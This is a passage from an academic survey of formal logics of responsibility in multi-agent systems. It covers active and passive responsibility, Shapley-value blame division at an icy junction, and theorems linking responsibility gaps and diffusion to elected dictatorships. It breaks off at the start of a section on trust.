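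The theorem behind this example is that if no agent anticipates passive responsibility for missing a goal under its own plan, the agents achieve the goal whenever it is possible. If they missed a possible goal, at least one agent would be contributively responsible and would have anticipated passive responsibility.

However, the agents may not have suitable plans. Suppose the two robots at the door want exactly one of them to go. If both go or both wait, each is passively responsible for the failure, since it could have prevented it by doing the opposite. Neither plan guarantees that a robot will avoid responsibility, so the theorem does not help them.

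Parker and colleagues prove that every agent has a plan that does not anticipate agentive active responsibility for a given outcome, so active responsibility is always avoidable. They suggest that this could help in building provably safe agents. But the guarantee is as weak as the rule against seeing to it that there is a jam, which neither robot at the door could break alone. In their example, two cars collide at a junction if both drive on at the same time. A car that drives on without any caution would still avoid active responsibility, because it cannot ensure a collision alone. Passive responsibility is a better test, since that car may become passively responsible for a collision.

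### Finding a strategy that avoids responsibility

In Parker and colleagues' model, plans are fixed sequences of actions, so an agent cannot react to what it observes. De Giacomo and colleagues instead consider strategies for one agent in an environment that may respond in any way its rules allow. They specify outcomes in LTLf, a logic that applies operators such as "eventually" and "always" to finite histories.

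This connects responsibility to strategy synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a strategy for a given goal. Three types of strategy from that field correspond to three kinds of responsibility:

| Strategy | What it achieves | Consequence for responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| winning | it reaches the goal whatever the environment does | active responsibility for reaching the goal, unless this was inevitable |
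| dominant | it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the environment does | no passive responsibility for missing the goal |
| best-effort | no other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes better | no inexcusable passive responsibility for missing the goal |

Passive responsibility is inexcusable if the agent had an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and would have been at least as good at preventing it as the agent's actual choice, whatever the environment did. De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot looking after a plant that should get water exactly once a day. The robot waters the plant in the morning, and in the evening it rains. The robot is passively responsible for the extra water, because the rain alone would have been enough. But it has an excuse, because if it had not watered the plant and the day had stayed dry, the plant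 would have got no water.

Some goals have no winning or dominant strategy, but every goal has a best-effort strategy, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. Every best-effort strategy is winning if a winning strategy exists, and dominant if a dominant one exists. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful of the three kinds, because an agent that avoids it does not have to check the other two separately.

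Whether an agent has an excuse can depend on how the designer describes the goal. Suppose both robots at the door go and get stuck. If the goal was to avoid a jam, neither robot has an excuse, because waiting prevents a jam whatever the other robot does. If the goal was for exactly one robot to go, each has an excuse, because waiting would have failed if the other robot had also waited.

The algorithm checks whether a strategy risks passive responsibility by looking for two histories in which the environment follows the same strategy. In one, the agent follows the strategy being tested and the bad outcome occurs, while in the other, the agent acts differently and the outcome does not occur. Checking for inexcusable responsibility is harder because the algorithm must also work out the best result the agent could have secured at each point.

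| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a fixed plan anticipate passive responsibility? | NP-complete |
| Does a strategy anticipate passive responsibility? | PSPACE-complete in the length of the outcome formula |
| Does a strategy anticipate inexcusable passive responsibility? | 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the outcome formula |
| Find a strategy that avoids inexcusable passive responsibility | 2EXPTIME-complete |

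Finding a winning strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so avoiding inexcusable responsibility is no harder in this sense than ordinary synthesis. Both strategy checks take time polynomial in the size of the strategy but are 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the environment's description. A long description can therefore make even the simpler check impractical.

An agent that avoids responsibility for one outcome may become responsible for another. A car that waits at the junction forever will never cause a collision, but it is actively responsible for not getting across. A designer therefore has to decide how much each outcome matters. Mu and Najib study agents that weigh the responsibility they may incur against their expected reward.

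## Dividing responsibility among agents

Anyone who has to divide a repair bill or a penalty among several responsible agents needs a number for each of them.

### Counting changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern call an agent critical if the outcome would have been different if that agent alone had acted differently. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent critical. An agent that is not a cause of the outcome has degree 0.

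Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any single vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters has degree 1, because the result would change if any one of them switched. Designers can use the same measure to find weak points in a system. If the system works only because of one component, that component has degree 1. If any one of three components is enough, each has degree 1/3, and the system still works after losing two.

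Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who did not know about a drug's fatal side effect has no blame given what the doctor believed, but may have a high degree of blame given what the doctor should have known. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, which a moral judgment must also consider.

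These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out another weakness: the degree depends on the size of the smallest set of changes but not on how many such sets there are. In an example from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021), a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a second gun that is already loaded. If all three do their part, each has degree 1/2, even though saving the prisoner would have required guard 3 and only one of the others to refrain. The resource game has the same structure, and the Shapley value gives guard 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

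### The icy junction

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value to divide responsibility in stochastic games, where actions may fail and strategies may be random. This requires a value for every coalition. A coalition's value is the lowest probability of the bad outcome that all other agents could achieve if the coalition's members kept the strategies they actually used.

In one example, two cars approach a junction in the snow and will crash unless at least one stops. Neither car brakes. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

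| Who keeps driving | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| both cars | nothing | 1 |
| car 1 | car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| car 2 | car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| nobody | both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Each car's Shapley share is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders.

| Order | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| car 1 joins first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
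| car 2 joins first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. It is the difference between the actual probability of a crash, 1, and the probability if both cars had braked, 0.12.

A car that brakes has a share of 0, even if its brakes fail and it crashes. If car 1 brakes and car 2 does not, car 2's share is 0.08, because braking would have lowered the risk from 0.2 to 0.12.

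The shares depend on the strategies and the odds, not on whether the cars collide, so they measure responsibility for a risk. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* explicitly holds groups responsible for an unacceptably high probability of harm, even if no harm follows.

### What the shares guarantee

The division has three properties that Mu and Najib group under fairness:

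- Efficiency: the shares add up to the attributable value.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0.

Efficiency is the main difference from Chockler and Halpern's measure, as the votes show.

| Vote | Degree of each winning voter | Shapley share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
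| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

(Baier and colleagues print 1/4 for the 7–4 vote, but seven equal shares of 1 have to be 1/7.)

Mu and Najib also claim, incorrectly, that an agent's share never falls when the outcome is described more broadly, and that shares for mutually exclusive outcomes add up, provided the broader outcome is avoidable. Suppose two agents each press a button. Each has a 1/2 share of the outcome "both pressed". The outcome "agent 1 pressed" is broader, but agent 2's share of it is 0. Agent 1's share of it is 1, but agent 1's shares of "both pressed" (1/2) and "only agent 1 pressed" (0) add up to 1/2.

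The proofs assume that higher coalition values lead to higher shares, but shares depend on the differences between values. The shares are still sensible here, since agent 2 had no influence over whether agent 1 pressed. In practice, though, an agent's share can depend heavily on how someone words the outcome.

### Checking shares and reacting to them

Mu and Najib add responsibility to probabilistic ATL, so a formula can express, for example, that car 1's share of responsibility for a crash in the next step is at most 0.1. The model-checking algorithm goes through the coalitions one at a time. Once it fixes the members' strategies, it only has to find the lowest probability the others can achieve, which takes polynomial time. It adds each coalition's result to a running total and keeps only the total. Model checking is therefore in PSPACE, the same upper bound as for the logic with rewards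 but without responsibility. The algorithm may still take exponential time, because it has to go through every coalition.

Agents that know how responsibility is assigned may change their behaviour. Mu and Najib give each agent a utility equal to its expected payoff minus its share of responsibility multiplied by λ, the weight the agent places on responsibility. They look for Nash equilibria, and give a polynomial-space method for cases where the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states.

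In the junction example, braking is worth 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2, not braking is worth 2 and 3 respectively, and a crash lowers their payoffs by 3 and 1. Car 1 always brakes, because braking gives it a higher payoff and makes a crash less likely. Car 2's average payoff is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 if it drives on and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it brakes. Driving on gives it a 0.08 share of responsibility, so it brakes only if 0.08λ exceeds the difference in payoff of 1.92, which requires λ to be greater than 24.

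Mu and Najib set λ to 10, which is too low to make car 2 brake, yet they report an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. Their calculation of this equilibrium gives car 1 no responsibility whatever the cars do, which contradicts the 0.64 they derive from their definition.

### Degrees of active and passive responsibility

The earlier *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) starts from active and passive responsibility instead. It defines degrees of responsibility as ratios of probabilities. For passive responsibility, the ratio compares the cases where the agent avoids the outcome by changing its own action with all the cases where the outcome does not occur.

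Suppose two agents both try to catch a ball and collide. If each catches or skips with probability 1/2, three of the four equally likely combinations avoid a collision. In one of those three, agent 1 skips while agent 2 still catches, so agent 1's passive degree is 1/3, as is agent 2's. These degrees need not add up to a fixed total, so they are less suitable for dividing a bill, but they distinguish two kinds of responsibility that the Shapley share merges, and a designer can weight each kind separately.

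In the paper's example of agents that minimise their responsibility for a collision or a dropped ball, agent 1 catches and agent 2 skips. With a single throw, they would avoid responsibility just as well if agent 2 caught and agent 1 skipped. As with the two robots at the door, wanting to avoid responsibility does not determine which agent should act.

### What the agents knew and when chance intervened

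Baier and colleagues also use Shapley shares, but in extensive-form games. These represent an interaction as a tree of successive moves, including moves by chance, and specify what each agent knows when it moves. A coalition can be responsible in three ways:

- Forward: before the game starts, it has a strategy that guarantees prevention.
- Strategic: at some point in what actually happened, it could have guaranteed prevention, given what it knew.
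- Causal: it could have prevented the outcome if the other agents had kept their strategies and chance had made the same choices.

In each case, the coalition must not contain a smaller coalition that also meets the condition. Suppose guard 1 loads the first gun, guard 2 does not fire it, and guard 3, who has seen all this, fires the second gun.

| Kind of responsibility | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
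|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| strategic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| causal, if guard 3 would have fired anyway | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| causal, if guard 3 would have held fire had the others done nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row describes a guard who fires only to finish what guard 1 started. We can distinguish it from the row above only if we know what guard 3 would have done in a situation that never arose.

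Baier and colleagues prove that a coalition can guarantee from the start that an outcome is prevented exactly when it contains a strategically responsible coalition for every course of events that ends in that outcome. The result assumes that agents remember what they have done and observed. Testing whether a given coalition is responsible takes polynomial time for all three kinds of responsibility, while computing an agent's share of responsibility is a counting problem in #P.

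The approach of Baier and colleagues offers another way to derive the shares at the icy junction. Suppose, as they suggest for cases of uncertainty, that chance decides which brakes would work before the cars choose.

| Brakes that would have worked | Probability | Car 1's causal share | Car 2's causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.32 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| only car 1's | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| only car 2's | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
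| neither | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 0.64 and 0.24 again. Chockler and Halpern's degree would be 1 for both cars in the first row, since either could have prevented the crash alone. The averages would then be 0.8 and 0.4. If the random outcome is instead settled only after a car brakes, no coalition could have guaranteed avoiding a crash, so nobody is responsible under Baier and colleagues' definition. Mu and Najib's values avoid this problem because they use probabilities instead of guarantees.

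The two approaches also disagree about a standard puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. In Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model, Suzy is the only cause. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if we allow the case where she does not throw and Billy's rock still misses, and 1/2 if we exclude that case as unrealistic. Baier and colleagues give Suzy and Billy 1/2 each. They object that nobody decides whether Billy's rock misses, and that if two assassins shot someone, we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. This is persuasive for moral responsibility, but Chockler and Halpern's answer is needed to identify which rock broke the bottle.

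### Better brakes, more responsibility

At the junction, both cars did the same thing, but car 1 bears more than twice as much responsibility because its brakes were better. If car 1's brakes fail with probability *q*₁ and car 2's with probability *q*₂, car 1's share is (1 − *q*₁)(1 + *q*₂)/2. Worse brakes therefore lower a car's own share and raise the other's, which gives an owner who wants to avoid responsibility a reason to neglect the brakes. If car 2's brakes were certain to fail, its share would fall from 0.24 to 0 and car 1's would rise from 0.64 to 0.8.

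One can reply that car 1 did have more power to prevent the crash. People's judgements partly support this reply. In an experiment reported in *Blame the skilled* (Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado, 2011), participants judging teams of darts players blamed skilled players more than unskilled ones for losses, but the credit they gave for wins did not vary significantly with skill. Mu and Najib's formula has no such difference between blame and credit. If both cars brake, it gives them shares of 0.64 and 0.24 for getting through safely.

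The incentive to neglect the brakes arises because the model starts after the owner has chosen whether to service them. Suppose car 2's owner skipped a service that would have reduced the failure probability to 0.2. If the model includes this choice, the coalition values become 1 for both cars, 0.2 for either car alone and 0.04 for the empty coalition, and each car's share is 0.48. The objection then applies only to agents that are less capable through no choice of their own, and it seems right that they bear less responsibility.

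### Whether the axioms are neutral

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) also uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blameworthiness, and argues that no other rule has a certain set of desirable properties. This result justifies choosing the Shapley value only for those who want exactly these properties.

Under efficiency, responsibility is a fixed amount to divide, which suits a repair bill but is less plausible for guilt. If a crime needs all of its hundred conspirators, each gets a share of 1/100, whereas Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of 1. Symmetry is also contestable, because it depends only on what agents could have changed. For example, the shares at the junction would stay the same even if traffic law required car 2 to give way.

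Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, propose a further property, performance monotonicity, which says that an agent should not get more blame for switching to behaviour that gives an equal or better result while the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. They prove that no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player property.

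A small example shows the conflict. Two robots can lift a table only if both try, and lifting it is worth 10. If robot 1 tries and robot 2 does nothing, robot 1 could not have improved the result, so its blame is 0 and robot 2's is 10. If neither tries, symmetry and efficiency require 5 each. But the result is equally bad in both cases, so performance monotonicity requires robot 1's blame to be the same in both.

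Here it seems right to blame robot 1 less for trying, which counts against performance monotonicity. The case for performance monotonicity is stronger if robot 1 can do something useful instead. Suppose robot 1 can sweep the floor, which is worth 2, and robot 2 does nothing either way. The table compares three rules that Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss. Marginal contribution sets each agent's blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone. Average participation takes the improvement each group could have made, divides it equally among the members that matter, and averages over all groups.

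| Rule | Icy junction: cars 1 and 2 | Robot 1 tries to lift: robots 1 and 2 | Robot 1 sweeps: robots 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.64, 0.24 | 1, 9 | 4, 4 |
| marginal contribution | 0.8, 0.4 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 |
| average participation | 0.41, 0.28 | 2.3, 5 | 1.3, 1.3 |
| avoidable loss | 0.88 | 10 | 8 |

Under the Shapley value, robot 1's blame rises from 1 to 4 when it takes the more useful action, so a robot that wanted to avoid blame would keep pulling at a table it cannot lift. Marginal contribution gives the robot the right incentive, but it assigns no blame in the last column, although the robots could have achieved 8 more by lifting together. In the other two columns, it assigns more blame than there was avoidable loss. Average participation never assigns too much blame and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned.

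Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same incentive problem in a simulation where one agent steered and a second could override it, incurring a penalty. Acting on a correct model of the first agent did not minimize the second agent's blame under the Shapley value, though it did under the other two rules.

Penalties based on Shapley shares can thus give agents the wrong incentives, even if the shares are a reasonable way to divide a bill. At the junction, if car 1 does not brake, car 2 could reduce the risk of a crash by 0.4 but would be penalised for only 0.24. A designer who wants to influence behaviour has reason to base penalties on marginal contribution instead, at least where agents can improve the result without coordinating.

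All these rules also require knowing the agents' strategies. When these are uncertain, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, so that no agent is blamed too much. Suppose we know from the records that car 2 never brakes and that car 1 brakes at most a quarter of the time. Car 1's lowest possible share is then 0.48 and car 2's is 0.20. If car 1 in fact never brakes, these shares leave 0.20 of the 0.88 unassigned.

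## Group decisions for which nobody or everybody is responsible

The Shapley value always divides the whole of an avoidable loss among the agents. Counterfactual responsibility may assign it to nobody, because it holds an agent responsible only if that agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed prevention. A group decision can therefore leave a responsibility gap, also called a responsibility void, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. It can also cause diffusion of responsibility, where two or more agents are each individually responsible for the same outcome. Diffusion lets each agent blame another, and people who share responsibility may all wait for somebody else to act.

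### Working backwards through a decision

A decision mechanism is a tree. At each node one agent chooses, or several choose at once, and every path ends in a leaf labelled with a decision. The labelling algorithm for ATL finds the nodes from which an agent can force a given decision, working backwards from the leaves with that decision. It labels a node where the agent moves if at least one of the next nodes is labelled, and a node where another agent moves only if all the next nodes are labelled.

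In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) apply the method to the US presidential veto. Congress can reject or pass a bill. If Congress passes it, the President can sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die.

| Situation | Who moves | Who can force a law | Who can force no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| new bill | Congress | Congress | Congress |
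| bill on the President's desk | President | Congress, President | nobody |
| vetoed bill | Congress | Congress | Congress |

If the President vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, both are responsible, because the President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto. If the process ends in any other way, only Congress is responsible. The model treats Congress as one agent that can always override a veto. A real override takes two-thirds of each house, so a Congress with enough votes to pass a bill may not have enough to override a veto.

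In a two-key missile launch, everybody or nobody is responsible, depending on the outcome. If a commander orders a launch, two officers decide at the same moment whether to turn their keys, and the missile launches only if both do. Each of the three can prevent a launch, so all three are responsible if one happens. But nobody can guarantee a launch at any point, since each officer needs the other, so nobody is responsible if the missile isn't launched, even if one officer turned the key and the other refused.

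### No gaps without a dictator

An agent is a dictator at a node if it can force any possible decision from there. It is a dictator of the whole mechanism if it is one at the start. In an elected dictatorship, every path passes through a node where some agent is a dictator. The earlier moves determine which agent becomes dictator, so no vote is necessary, and different paths may lead to different dictators.

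In their other 2025 paper, on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao study mechanisms with two possible outcomes in which agents may move simultaneously but know everything that has happened so far. Their main theorem is that such a mechanism has no responsibility gap exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

One direction is easy. Whatever the outcome, the dictator on that path could have forced the other one, so the dictator is responsible.

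For the other direction, suppose some path contains no dictator. At the first node on this path where an agent can force an outcome, say "yes", that agent cannot also force "no", or it would be a dictator. If it plays its strategy for "yes", the other agents can respond at each step so that it never gains the power to force "no". They cannot force "no" themselves, because the first agent can still force "yes". The outcome is "yes", and nobody could ever have guaranteed anything else, so there is a gap.

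The two-key launch has no dictator at any point, so the theorem implies that it has a gap. An engineer could remove the gap by having the commander choose which officer decides alone. The chosen officer would then be responsible whether or not the missile was launched. But that officer could also launch it alone, which the second key was meant to prevent.

The exact match no longer holds when agents do not know everything that has happened. When Bob draws a straw, he is a dictator in the sense just defined, but he doesn't know which straw wins, so he is not responsible for losing and the gap remains. If on every path some agent *knows how* to force either outcome, there is no gap. According to Jiang and Naumov, the class of gap-free mechanisms lies strictly between the classes of epistemic and semi-epistemic elected dictatorships.

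### No diffusion without a dictator

Naumov and Tao prove that any sequential mechanism that never leads to diffusion is an elected dictatorship. In a sequential mechanism, one agent moves at a time and sees all earlier moves. The theorem holds for any number of possible decisions.

In outline, one agent makes the last real choice and picks, say, decision Y. If a different agent could have ruled out Y earlier, both agents could have prevented it, which is diffusion. Without diffusion, then, no earlier agent can rule out any decision. All the decisions are still open when the last agent chooses, so that agent is a dictator.

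Actual trees are messier, since an agent may move several times in a row or face choices that make no difference. Naumov and Tao therefore use bisimulation, a technique for showing that two systems behave alike, to replace the tree with the smallest one that behaves the same way. They show that this changes neither who is responsible nor whether there is an elected dictatorship, and then prove the theorem for the smallest tree.

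With only two agents, a mechanism without diffusion must have a dictator from the start. The process can be treated as a game won by the first agent to become a dictator. One of the two must win on every path, and in a finite game of this kind one player always has a winning strategy. That player can become the dictator and then force any decision, so it was already a dictator at the start. This argument does not extend to three agents. If agent 1 must choose whether agent 2 or agent 3 decides, there is no diffusion and nobody is a dictator at the start.

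The veto shows that the converse of the theorem is false. Congress can force either result from the start, so the mechanism is a dictatorship and therefore also an elected dictatorship. Calling it an elected dictatorship contradicts the paper's introduction but follows from the paper's definitions. Yet when Congress lets a vetoed bill die, responsibility is diffuse. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, there was no President to veto bills, so only Congress was ever responsible.

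The theorem also depends on agents moving one at a time. In a majority vote by secret ballot among three people, no voter can guarantee either result. Nobody is ever responsible, so there is no diffusion, and there is no dictator either. But every result is now a gap. If the same three people vote aloud in the order A, B, C, the picture changes:

| A's vote | B's vote | C's vote | Result | Who is responsible |
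|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | either | passes | nobody |
| yes | no | yes | passes | C |
| yes | no | no | fails | B and C |

If A votes yes and the motion fails, B shares responsibility with C, because B could have passed it by also voting yes. The cases where A votes no are symmetric. Voting aloud closes some of the responsibility gaps of the secret ballot but introduces diffusion of responsibility.

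### When only the bad outcome matters

Jiang and Naumov count responsibility only for a specified bad outcome, such as a missile launch, because usually nobody needs to answer for a missile that isn't launched. In their mechanisms, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing the earlier choices.

There can then be no gaps even without a dictator. In one of their examples, two factories each hold 10 kg of a pollutant, and it takes 15 kg to kill the fish in a river, so neither factory can kill them alone. If both dump their waste, each could have prevented the deaths, so there is diffusion but no gap.

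The order in which agents decide can change who is responsible. For example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition whose rules require a man and a woman from each team to wear the same colour. If they choose colours independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so a mismatch leaves a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, each of the men can match her, so both are responsible for a mismatch. If Ann chooses last, she alone is responsible. Jiang and Naumov give traffic rules as a practical use, since a "give way" sign puts the drivers' decisions in order and makes it clear who is responsible for a crash. Ordering decisions can't remove diffusion that exists when agents act simultaneously, because any agent who could guarantee prevention in that case can still do so when decisions are ordered.

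Jiang and Naumov stress that many mechanisms avoid both gaps and diffusion, but their lemmas imply that all of these are elected dictatorships if both the good and the bad outcome are possible. On any path, some agent is the first who can guarantee the good outcome. If a later agent's choice could still affect the outcome, the two would sometimes share responsibility, which is diffusion. So the first agent's choice settles the outcome, which makes that agent a dictator. Ignoring good outcomes helps a designer who wants to avoid gaps, but not one who wants exactly one responsible agent every time.

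How hard it is to test a mechanism depends on how it is described. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows that model checking takes polynomial time if the input is the whole game tree. But a tree for twenty agents with two actions each has more than a million leaves. Jiang and Naumov consider a more compact description, a propositional formula that specifies which combinations of actions are acceptable.

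| Question about a compactly described mechanism | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it free of diffusion? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it free of gaps? | Π₃ᵖ-complete |
| Is it free of both? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

An agent is responsible if *there is* an action that works *for all* later choices. A mechanism is free of gaps if this is true of some agent *for all* bad combinations, which gives three alternating quantifiers. Surprisingly, testing for both properties is easier than testing for gaps alone, again because no later choice can matter once some agent has been able to guarantee the good outcome. The algorithm therefore only has to find one combination that ends well, instead of checking an action against all later choices.

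### Closing gaps with more kinds of responsibility

Having agents decide in sequence does not remove every responsibility gap. If the clemency board decides before the governor and refuses to support a prisoner, still nobody is counterfactually responsible.

Shi closes this gap by adding responsibility for seeing to an outcome. An agent has this responsibility if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last possibility of a different outcome. The board meets all three conditions, but the governor does not meet the third because the governor never got to act.

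Suppose an agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it, or if it could have guaranteed it throughout and removed the last alternative. When two agents take turns, at least one is then always responsible. If neither could ever have prevented the outcome, both could have guaranteed it throughout, and one of them must have removed the last alternative. This argument fails with three agents. If A and then B vote yes aloud in a majority vote, B's vote settles the result, but B could not have guaranteed it before A voted.

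Another approach is to ask who is responsible for the gap itself. Suppose three factories act in the order A, B, C, and each has 20 kg of the pollutant, which is enough on its own to kill the fish. A stays clean, but B and C dump their waste. B could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, since C might have killed them anyway. But if B had stayed clean, C would have been responsible for any deaths. B is therefore second-order responsible, meaning that it could have ensured that someone was to blame if the fish died. If A dumps its waste, the same reasoning applies one step earlier, and A is third-order responsible.

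Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*. Deciding whether order *d* is enough is complete for a complexity class defined by 2*d* + 1 alternating quantifiers.

Higher-order responsibility can identify the right agent for a strange reason. B seems responsible because it killed the fish, not because it failed to leave C to take the blame. Shi's definition also identifies B, and does so more directly. Higher-order responsibility also doesn't always identify a single agent, although Jiang and Naumov suggest that it does when they recommend it over blaming a group. If passing the motion is the bad outcome in the vote aloud, and A and B both vote yes, then both are second-order responsible, because each could have avoided the responsibility gap by voting no.

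### Voids in committees

The theorems so far require an agent to be able to *guarantee* preventing the outcome, which members of a committee rarely can. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees 2018) uses a weaker condition, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it contributed causally, in the sense of the NESS test, and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute. The officer who refuses to turn a key is now responsible for the failure to launch.

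Some responsibility gaps remain, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say at which of two places. Each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place, and they go to different ones. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

Braham and van Hees worry about fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly among Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favour. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man, and the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie.

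Braham and van Hees prove that when there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure without voids or fragmentation must have a dictator. This result differs from Naumov and Tao's. If all members are responsible for exactly the same features, Naumov and Tao count this as diffusion, while Braham and van Hees count it as the ideal, though only a dictatorship can guarantee it without leaving voids.

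Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators. Fragmentation often only reflects the different things people did. But it also has a drawback, which they illustrate with the 2000 US presidential election. People in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because voting for Al Gore would have made them less likely to contribute to it. To avoid that responsibility, they would have had to vote against their first choice.

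In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) use dominance instead of probabilities. A member is responsible for a decision unless their vote was a best-effort strategy for avoiding it, meaning that no other vote would always have done at least as well and sometimes better.

Duijf and Van De Putte apply their definition to the discursive dilemma, a standard argument for the existence of responsibility voids. A committee invites a job candidate only if a majority agrees that she is good at research, good at teaching and willing to do administration. Each of the three members thinks she fails on a different criterion. Every criterion gets two votes out of three, so the committee invites someone every member would have turned down. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that none of them is responsible. But each could have done more to avoid the invitation by voting no on all three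 criteria, so all three are responsible under Duijf and Van De Putte's definition. This assumes that members may vote against their honest opinion, which Pettit's conclusion depends on denying.

A different committee does have voids. Three experts decide whether to adopt a farm policy by majority vote on three questions:

1. Would the policy make farmers less equal?
2. Would it produce a food surplus?
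3. Does society need a surplus?

The experts adopt the policy only if the answer to the first question is no and the other two answers match. All three experts answer no, yes, no, so they reject the policy. An expert who wanted to avoid the rejection could have changed an answer to make the last two match. But if the other experts had voted differently, the same change could have caused a mismatch. No alternative is better however the others vote, so nobody is responsible.

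The difference is that good teaching always counts in a candidate's favour, while a surplus counts for or against the policy depending on the need. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that a yes-or-no procedure has no voids if each criterion always counts in the same direction. The result assumes at least three members and rules out criteria on which one member can overrule all the others. Under this definition, a committee can avoid voids without giving anyone dictatorial power.

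### The price of sharing power

The dictatorship theorems establish that if accountability requires one identifiable agent that could have guaranteed a different result, then power over that result has to end up with one agent. They do not establish that groups must always choose between sharing power and holding somebody accountable.

But this standard is demanding, and adopting it already assumes much of the conclusion. If an outcome was not inevitable, someone always has contributive responsibility for it, and this does not require a dictator. Diffusion is also not always a defect. The two-key rule makes three people responsible for a launch because each of them can stop it, and a design with less diffusion would have fewer safeguards.

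The case of the friends who missed each other is harder to resolve by changing the definition. The Shapley value would give each friend half the responsibility, but it is doubtful that either did anything wrong. They missed each other because they had no plan, and making one was a task for the two of them together. Collective responsibility is appealing here because it holds a group responsible for what its members could have prevented by coordinating. All the agents together can bring about any outcome the mechanism allows, so some group can always be held responsible for an avoidable outcome.

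In the usual formal version, as Jiang and Naumov describe it, blame falls on a minimal group that could have prevented the outcome. That group can include people who did their part. Suppose the commander orders a launch, officer 1 refuses and officer 2 turns the key. After the order, only the two officers together could have guaranteed a launch, so both are blamed for the lack of one, even though officer 2 could not have done more. The Shapley shares are more informative here because they assign all the responsibility to officer 1.

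Pettit instead holds the committee itself responsible as an agent, over and above its members. The practical argument is that people could otherwise arrange their decisions so that nobody has to answer for them. This view suits a company or a hiring committee better than two friends without a plan. Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* accordingly distinguishes diffuse, teleological and agential collectives (roughly, mere collections of people, groups with a common aim, and groups that can decide as one) and asks which of them can bear causal, moral or prospective responsibility.

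An organisation can also settle in advance who will pay. For example, a rule can make a firm liable for whatever its purchasing programs jointly agree to, even if no single program could have prevented the agreement. The injured party then gets compensation, but the firm still has to work out which program to change.

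## Trust as a belief about another agent

Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. Before that, each agent has to decide which other agents to rely on, so it needs beliefs about what they can and will do. The agent that trusts is the truster, and the agent it trusts is the trustee.

The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone analyse trust as a goal combined with beliefs about the trustee. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, state their definition as four conditions. A buyer trusts a seller to send a product if:

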